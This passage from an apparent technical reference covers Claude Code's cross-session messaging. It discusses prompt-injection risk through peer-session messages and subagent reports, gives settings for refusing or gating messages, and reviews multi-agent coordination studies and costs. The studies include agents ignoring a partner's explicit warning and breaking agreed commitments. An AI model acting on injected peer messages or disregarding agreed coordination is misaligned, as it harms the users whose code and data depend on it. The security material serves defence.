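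That leaves about 17%, and Anthropic writes that protection at the level of the model and its classifiers will never be fully effective. It recommends also limiting what an agent can reach, using measures such as sandboxes and network controls. It lists "multi-agent trust escalation" among future risks. If an agent trusts a subagent's report more than the web page behind it, the report becomes a new route for prompt injection. A message from a peer session creates much the same risk.

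The security blogger wunderwuzzi (2026) puts more weight on those limits, arguing in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that auto mode is no substitute for running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it. A test that Anthropic commissioned found a 0.00% attack success rate for Opus 5 in auto mode, but wunderwuzzi disputes that figure, having measured a far higher rate in a small sample.

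The two sides mostly agree about isolation but differ over how much a user can safely rely on auto mode without it. The messaging defaults seem reasonable for two sessions working on the same trusted code with the same access, because a bad message adds little to what could already go wrong in either session. They are much harder to defend when one session reads material from strangers and the other can reach customer data, so a user with that arrangement should restrict messaging.

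### Restricting messages

#### Require approval when a message leaves the machine

The mildest restriction is `isolatePeerMachines`:

```json
{
  "isolatePeerMachines": true
}
```

Claude Code has a setting that makes it ask the user before Claude sends anything to a session on another machine or in the cloud, even if the sending session bypasses ordinary prompts. A value of `true` in any settings file turns the requirement on, so a repository can turn it on for everyone who works in it but can't turn it off.

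The drawback is an interruption for each message, and an unattended session may have nobody to answer. The setting covers only outgoing messages, so a user with a laptop and a desktop needs it on both. It doesn't affect messages between sessions on the same machine, including the one about the signature check.

#### Refuse incoming messages

Setting `crossSessionInbound` to `refuse` protects a session from all messages sent by other sessions. To apply the setting to one project without affecting colleagues, the user can put it in `.claude/settings.local.json`, the personal settings file for that project.

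The session loses useful warnings along with harmful messages. It also loses notices that another session has gone idle and the reports its own scripts post to its inbox. Claude can still send messages from the session, but it won't receive the replies.

#### Deny the tools

A deny rule works in the other direction, by stopping Claude from sending. This suits a session that reads a lot of untrusted material:

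```bash
claude --name research \
  --settings '{"permissions": {"deny": ["SendMessage", "ListAgents"]}}'
```

Claude in the `research` session can still report its findings to the user, who decides what to pass on. But it could also write them to a file that Claude in another session later opens, so sensitive sessions shouldn't share the `research` session's working directory.

The main drawback of the deny rule is that it also blocks messages to subagents and agent teams. The rule can contain only the bare tool name, so the user can't block messages to other sessions and keep the rest. It also doesn't stop incoming messages. Denying only `ListAgents` doesn't reliably prevent messages to other sessions, because an @-mention lets Claude send one without listing the sessions first.

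#### Block messaging across an organisation

An administrator can combine both restrictions in managed settings, which developers can't loosen:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["SendMessage", "ListAgents"]
  },
  "crossSessionInbound": "refuse"
}
```

Sessions still create their inbox sockets, but Claude Code drops any message that arrives. Every developer also loses the ability to message subagents and teams. Some may go back to sharing notes through files, which can contain the same false claims without a label naming the sending session.

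The policy goes in a file called `managed-settings.json`. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives the folder for each system:

- Windows: `C:\Program Files\ClaudeCode`
- Linux, including WSL: `/etc/claude-code`
- macOS: `/Library/Application Support/ClaudeCode`

Delivering settings from two places is the easiest mistake to make. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains a policy and ignores most of the others' contents without warning. If a company already manages something else through the claude.ai admin console, a messaging block in a local file may have no effect. To fix this, the administrator can add the block to the console policy or set `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge` there, which requires version 2.1.242.

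Cloud sessions hosted by Anthropic don't read files on the developer's machine, so they need the console policy too. Sessions on Bedrock and similar providers don't fetch the console policy, so they need a file or a device-management profile.

After deployment, the "Setting sources" line in `/status` should name the managed source, but this confirms only that a policy has loaded. To test the block itself, an administrator can deploy `refuse` first and send a test message between two interactive sessions. The sender should be told that the other session isn't accepting messages. The administrator can then add the deny rules.

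### Recommended settings

#### A solo developer

Most solo developers can leave local messaging on. Anyone who uses Remote Control should add `isolatePeerMachines` to `~/.claude/settings.json`. Messages to other machines are usually rare enough that the prompts this setting adds won't become a nuisance.

Sessions with unusual access need separate treatment. A session that reads unfamiliar websites or repositories should start with `SendMessage` denied, preferably in a sandbox or container. A session that can reach production should run in Manual mode and refuse messages. A few lines in `CLAUDE.md` can help with honest mistakes in the others:

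```text
When you message another session, give the source of each claim
and say whether you checked it.
Before acting on a message from another session, check its claims
against the repository.
```

Claude may not always follow these instructions, so they don't replace the settings for the two riskier sessions.

#### A shared server

Each person on a shared server should have a separate account, because Claude Code depends on the operating system's accounts to protect users from one another. With separate accounts, sharing the machine doesn't by itself require further restrictions.

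If several people log in to one account, that protection disappears, and Claude in one person's session can find and message the others' sessions. The proper fix is to give each person a separate account. Until then, the administrator can put `refuse` in the server's managed settings file. Putting `refuse` in the shared account's own settings is weaker, because anyone using the account can edit that file or override it with `--settings` when starting a session.

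#### A regulated company

A company that handles confidential or regulated data should start with messaging off and allow it later for teams that need it. The full block is the simplest choice if developers don't use agent teams and don't need Claude to message its subagents.

Companies that do need those features can leave `SendMessage` available and use this policy:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
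    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "crossSessionInbound": "refuse",
  "isolatePeerMachines": true
}
```

Sessions under this policy refuse one another's messages and need the user's approval to message a session outside the company's control. Claude can probably still message its subagents and teammates, but the administrator should test this on one machine before a wider rollout.

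The policy also turns off bypass mode. This is a sensible precaution, but if the company later removed `refuse`, every session would count as prompting, and the default rule would deliver messages between them without holding any for approval. A team that wants a person to approve messages before delivery should replace `refuse` with `hold` instead of removing it.

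## Whether messaging improves the work

Even an accurate message that arrives safely may not be worth sending. The programmer may have a better way to share the information, Claude in the other session may not use it well, and waking an idle session costs money.

### Choosing a method

Anthropic recommends messaging for independent sessions that the user starts and steers. Other features suit other arrangements better:

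| Method | What the sessions share | Who coordinates | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | Text that Claude writes | The user, though Claude may send a warning unprompted | A finding, decision or status that another running session needs |
| Resuming a session | The whole conversation | The user | Continuing the same job in another terminal |
| Subagents | A task description, then a report | Claude in the parent session | A side job with a clear result |
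| Agent team | A task list and messages | Claude in the session that started the team | A large job planned as a whole |
| Separate worktrees | Git history, but not working files | The user, mostly when merging | Simultaneous edits to one repository |
| One session for everything | One context | Claude in that session | Tasks that depend closely on each other |

In the renamed-column example, a message is enough if Claude in the payments session needs only the new name and the state of each database. If it also needs to know why the column changed and which alternatives the programmer rejected, a three-line message will leave out most of that, while resuming the migration conversation keeps it all. Hoppe also mentions two commands for reusing a conversation. `/branch` starts a new direction from the current point, and `/fork` copies the conversation into a new background session.

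Keeping the earlier conversation isn't always an advantage, though. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) took programs that an agent had been building for 8 to 12 hours and compared an agent that resumed the old conversation with one that started a new conversation with the same code. The agent with the new conversation was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, but the final scores were usually close. The test used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so the result may not apply to Claude Code.

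Hoppe recommends files for anything that should outlast both sessions. The rename belongs in the project's documentation as well as in a message, because a session that starts next week won't receive the message or the conversation behind it.

### A problem that worktrees solve

Vonk describes losing an afternoon to two sessions open in the same directory, each working on a different article. Claude in one session switched branches to finish a pull request. Claude in the other didn't notice, committed its fix and pushed. Git printed "Everything up-to-date", but the fix was on a branch nobody was looking at.

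This happened because a Git working directory has only one `HEAD`, the pointer to the current branch. When one session switches branches, it switches them for every session in that directory. Vonk points out that a message announcing the switch would arrive after the damage was done. A warning sent beforehand might help, but Claude in the first session would have to foresee the problem, and Claude in the second would have to read the warning before its next commit.

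Giving each session its own worktree removes the problem, because each worktree has its own `HEAD`. Vonk made this a project rule, hasn't had the problem since, and kept the rule after messaging became available.

The renamed column shows the opposite limit. Separate worktrees keep edits apart, but they didn't stop the payments code from using the old name. Claude can learn from a message that an edit elsewhere has made its assumptions wrong, so two sessions changing related code may well need both worktrees and messaging.

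### How much an accurate message can help

No controlled test of Claude Code's own messaging feature seems to have been published, so the evidence comes from experiments with other message channels.

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, tested a case similar to the renamed column. They changed helper functions in Django, a web framework, by renaming them, adding a required argument or changing what they returned. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then wrote code that used a helper without seeing the change. In 105 of 108 runs, tests that passed with either the helper change or the new code alone failed when the two were combined.

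When the model first received a short description of the other change, 89 of the 108 runs (82%) avoided the failure. In a simpler version with invented helpers, messages of about 130 tokens cut the average number of new test failures from 2.50 to 0.04.

This is good evidence that the right message can prevent some kinds of mistakes. But a program generated the messages from the known change, so they were accurate and complete, and they described finished work. Xia and colleagues didn't test messages that agents write while the work is in progress.

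It is also unclear how often such clashes happen. The same study took 417 pairs of related changes from Django's history and had a model redo them separately. Combining the changes caused a failure in only one of 834 runs. The original changes had been reviewed, which had probably made them compatible, so two live sessions may clash more often. Still, a programmer whose sessions work on unrelated parts of a project may get very little from messaging.

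### When agents write their own messages

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the setup closest to the one this reference describes. They ran two agents at once in Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, each with its own task and its own copy of the repository. The agents succeeded only if their combined code passed the tests for both tasks.

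The study used two kinds of task pair. In complementary pairs, the two pieces of code had to agree on an interface, such as a function's name or the form of its data. In contradictory pairs, both tasks required changes to the same code that clashed if simply merged, although a joint solution existed. Opus 4.8 worked on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs:

| Setup | Contradictory: success | Contradictory: cost | Complementary: success | Complementary: cost |
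|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent giving each task to a subagent | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two at once, messaging freely through a shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
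| Two at once, with inboxes and instructions to agree on each change | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |

The cost columns compare token use with that of one agent doing both tasks, after weighting each type of token roughly by its price.

Free messaging made little difference. The most structured form of messaging raised the success rate on contradictory pairs from 16% to 32%, but a single agent succeeded about twice as often at less than half the cost. On complementary pairs, the most structured form did as well as running the agents one after the other.

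The middle rows matter most for someone who controls both sessions. A fixed order is impractical for hundreds of developers, according to the study, but one programmer can easily finish the migration before starting the payments work. If two tasks clearly touch the same code, one session or two consecutive ones should usually work better than two sessions exchanging messages. Messaging makes more sense when the programmer discovers the overlap after both sessions have started.

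#### Late reading and broken agreements

Mediratta and colleagues found that the agents discussed the code connecting their tasks in 88% of contradictory conversations and 76% of complementary ones. But the agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read only 21–23% before making their first edit. They had to check for messages themselves and mostly did so at the beginning and end of their work.

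In Claude Code, the receiving Claude doesn't have to remember to check for messages. Forgetting to check was one of the main causes of failure in the study, so the messaging results may understate what Claude Code's feature can do.

But delivering messages quickly didn't solve the problem in an earlier experiment. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a pair a different feature to add to the same project, and inserted each message into the recipient's next step. The 652 tasks came from 12 open-source libraries. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pairs succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent adding both features.

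Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models tested, but they didn't significantly raise the success rate for any of them. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still choose incompatible values or designs. In one exchange quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an agent warned its partner that adding a certain section would cause a merge conflict, and the partner replied that it would add the complete section anyway.

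Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and attributed 42% to an agent ignoring what its partner had clearly said it was doing, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. Better wording would directly address only the last group.

In the later study, Opus 4.8 agents had a slightly different problem. They often tried to keep their agreements but failed. For example, each agent might leave the merge to the other, or one might cause a conflict by changing the quotation marks or import order in code they had agreed on.

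#### What the better conversations had in common

In *CooperBench*, pairs had merge conflicts in 29.4% of runs when the first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. Pairs also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often in runs without conflicts.

Making one agent responsible for disputed code also seems to help. In one variant of the Opus 4.8 experiment, each agent also received its partner's task and an instruction to solve both together. Pairs that gave one agent responsibility for the disputed code succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest.

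These are correlations, and easier tasks may simply have produced clearer conversations. Even so, asking for a plan and an owner costs little. Before starting the migration, the programmer could type:

```text
Before you edit anything, tell payments-api which files and names you will change.
Agree which session will edit the shared users code, and leave that code to it.
```

This is probably more useful than asking the sessions to "stay in sync", which doesn't specify when to send messages or what to include in them.

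### Whether newer models do better

The studies tested different models on different tasks, so they don't clearly show whether messaging improves the work. *CooperBench* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2 and two Qwen3 models, all now more than a year old, and reported vague, badly timed and inaccurate messages. Mediratta and colleagues found that Opus 4.8's messages were much more relevant, which suggests that the content of messages has improved more than the coordination between agents.

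The paper's results are similar for three newer models whose weights anyone can download (GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash Next), each run in both Claude Code and Codex. On average, free messaging raised success from 19% to 24% on contradictory pairs and from 58% to 66% on complementary ones, compared with agents that knew about each other but couldn't talk. These gains were small but fairly consistent, and messaging used more tokens. A single agent given both tasks reached 60% on contradictory pairs and 72% on complementary ones.

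None of these messaging experiments included Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. Better models could write more useful messages and act on them more reliably. They could also have less need for messages, because a single session could handle both tasks or Claude could find the changed column itself.

### What studies of larger groups add

Research on agents that share one job gives some support to the second possibility. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of agent group on six sets of tasks, using matched computing budgets. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

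The results depended heavily on the task. A group under a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent at financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions. Every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than one agent on a planning task whose steps had to be done in order.

Results for software repair were closer to the second case. A single agent solved 52.2% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports, while the groups solved between 44.4% and 51.1%. Agents that exchanged messages as equals, the arrangement most like two independent sessions, solved 49.4%. Each combination of model and group was tested on only 20 of these tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

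The best predictor of whether a group helped was how well one agent did alone. Groups tended to stop helping once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. In the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues report that this threshold correctly predicted the effect in 94% of validation cases on software and terminal tasks. They call it a practical rule for choosing, not a universal law. The rule applies to dividing one job among agents, which is different from warning a session about another job already under way.

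Lyu and colleagues tested more recent models, including Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. The agents had to build whole programs from a specification or from a working copy they could run but not read. On ten randomly chosen tasks with a working copy, Opus 5.5 passed an average of 95.5% of hidden tests when it could use subagents and 90.7% alone, but the runs with subagents cost 3.1 times as much. On ten tasks with only a written specification, it scored 90.5% with subagents and 94.4% alone.

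On hard tasks, the average gain from subagents shrank from 8.8 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The newest model worked longer alone before stopping. With GPT-5.6 Sol, adding one sentence that told a single agent to examine the working copy first improved results by 6.7 points and cost 50% more, while subagents cost 275% more. It is therefore worth asking the existing session to check its work properly before adding another.

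#### Common causes of failure

An older study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), sorted failures into 14 types. The study's dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven systems, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) attributes about 42% of the failures to poor specifications or system design, 37% to misunderstandings between agents, and the rest to errors in checking or stopping. If those proportions are roughly right for Claude Code, many failures would remain even with better messages, because the tasks themselves were unclear.

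Messages can also introduce errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs, some of them on coding tasks. Many failures appeared only after agents had seen one another's answers, and groups sometimes suppressed a correct minority view. Claude in the payments session might likewise give up a correct reading of the database because another session confidently contradicts it.

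#### Large projects built by many agents

Published accounts of large projects seem to suggest the opposite. Lyu and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes* (2026), in which 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build a bootable Linux kernel. Mediratta and colleagues mention mathematical proof search as another area where large groups of agents have worked.

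These projects show that many agents can produce something substantial together, but not that messages between the agents were responsible, or that one agent with the same budget would have done worse. The work also had unusually good checks. The compiler team could compare its results with those of GCC, an established compiler, and a proof is either valid or invalid. One agent's errors are easier to catch in those conditions than in a payments API with patchy tests.

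The integration problem remains even in large builds. When Lyu and colleagues had an agent and its subagents rebuild the Lua programming language, the group failed 76 tests that a single agent passed. Of those, 69 depended on a connection between modules that no agent had been assigned to build.

A larger group of agents can use fewer tokens per agent and still produce code that doesn't fit together. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, although total use kept rising. In a small *CooperBench* trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

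### What it costs to wake an idle session

The text of a message uses few tokens. When a message starts a new turn, the model also has to process the receiving session's context again, which uses more.

Suppose that context contains 150,000 tokens and the model is Claude Fable 5.2, priced at $8 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. The cache is a stored copy of text the model has already processed, and it lasts only for a limited time:

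```text
Still cached:      150,000 × $0.20 / 1,000,000 = $0.03
No longer cached:  150,000 × $8.00 / 1,000,000 = $1.20
```

These figures leave out Claude's output and any charge for writing the context back into the cache. Prices and cache lifetimes change, so a team should use the current values for its own model and plan.

Claude Code sends the context again after each round of tool calls, normally at the cached price. If Claude makes ten calls one after another, the ten requests after the first add about $0.30. Repeated input for the whole turn then costs about $0.33 if the context was still cached at the start, or $1.50 if it wasn't.

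A message to a busy session costs much less than one to a session that has been idle long enough to lose its cache, because the model was going to process the busy session's context anyway. At the ordinary input price, a 200-token message adds $0.0016 when the model first reads it and very little on later requests.

An acknowledgement can double the cost of a message. If the migration session also has 150,000 uncached tokens and is idle when the reply arrives, reading "Thanks, I'll update the queries" costs another $1.20. Thirty progress reports sent overnight to an idle session could cost $36 in input if the cache expired between them, while a single report at the end would cost $1.20.

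Waking the session costs $1.20, as much as 40 further requests with a 150,000-token context at the cached price. The warning about `users.name` covers that cost if it saves Claude 40 tool calls spent looking for a fault in the wrong place, even before counting the programmer's time. A warning about a change that doesn't affect the payments code saves nothing.

Running `/compact` before leaving a session idle can also reduce the cost. If it shrinks the context to 20,000 tokens, an uncached message costs about $0.16 to read instead of $1.20. But the summary may omit a detail Claude later needs to judge the message.

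### A test a team can run

A team can find out whether messaging helps on its own code by giving Claude the same pairs of tasks with and without messaging. Twenty pairs would be a reasonable start. Some should share an interface, as the migration and payments tasks do, and some should be unrelated. If every pair is likely to clash, messaging will look more useful than it is in ordinary work.

For each pair:

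1. Start both sessions from the same commit, in separate worktrees and with separate test databases. Use the same model, Claude Code version and permission mode throughout.
2. Give each session only its own task. Don't mention the other session, so that the test also measures whether Claude sends useful warnings unprompted.
3. Run the pair once with messages accepted and once with them refused, choosing the order at random. Start new sessions each time so that nothing carries over.
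4. Merge the results and run the tests for both tasks. Keep those tests hidden from Claude until then.

The programmer can switch between the two conditions at launch:

```bash
# With messaging
claude --name task-a --settings '{"crossSessionInbound": "accept"}'

# Without messaging
claude --name task-a --settings '{"crossSessionInbound": "refuse"}'
```

The second session needs the same setting under a different name. Unlike denying the tool, refusing messages leaves `SendMessage` available for subagents. Claude may occasionally waste a call on a message the other session refuses, but that should have little effect on the result. No other sessions should be running, because Claude could message those too.

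Before starting, the team should agree on what to count:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Conflicts | Git merge conflicts, and tests that pass with each change alone but fail with both |
| Rework | Lines that Claude or the programmer rewrites after the first merge to make both sets of tests pass |
| Tokens | Ordinary input, cache reads, cache writes and output in both sessions, at current prices |
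| Human interruptions | Every prompt, approval or correction after the initial task, and the minutes it takes |

The definition of a conflicting test comes from Xia and colleagues, who had to correct their first attempt. They initially ran each change against only its own tests but ran the combined code against both sets, which made some existing faults look like conflicts. They also let the agents' edits to test files affect the grading. The corrected method discards those edits and runs the full set of tests every time.

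The programmer should help as they normally would in both conditions, including by copying information between terminals. Otherwise, the test would compare messaging with a programmer who doesn't step in when two sessions conflict. Each intervention counts as an interruption, so if the main benefit of messaging is that the programmer has less information to copy, it will appear as fewer interruptions.

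Random variation between runs can easily hide the effect of messaging. Lyu and colleagues found that two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 percentage points on average. When they repeated their comparison, the apparent benefit of subagents changed sign on 10 of 30 tasks. If the budget allows, the team should run each pair three times in each condition and use the majority result.

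When each run is scored as a success or failure, only pairs whose two results differ help show which condition is better. Suppose only the run with messaging succeeds in eight pairs, and only the run without it succeeds in two. If messaging made no difference, an exact two-sided test puts the probability of a split at least this uneven at about 11%. For a nine-to-one split, the probability is about 2%. A team that sees an eight-to-two split should add more pairs before changing how it works.

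The team could also run each pair as a single session that does both tasks, since that setup did best in the experiment with Opus 4.8 and may beat the other two. If it does, the team can use messaging only for overlaps it didn't foresee.
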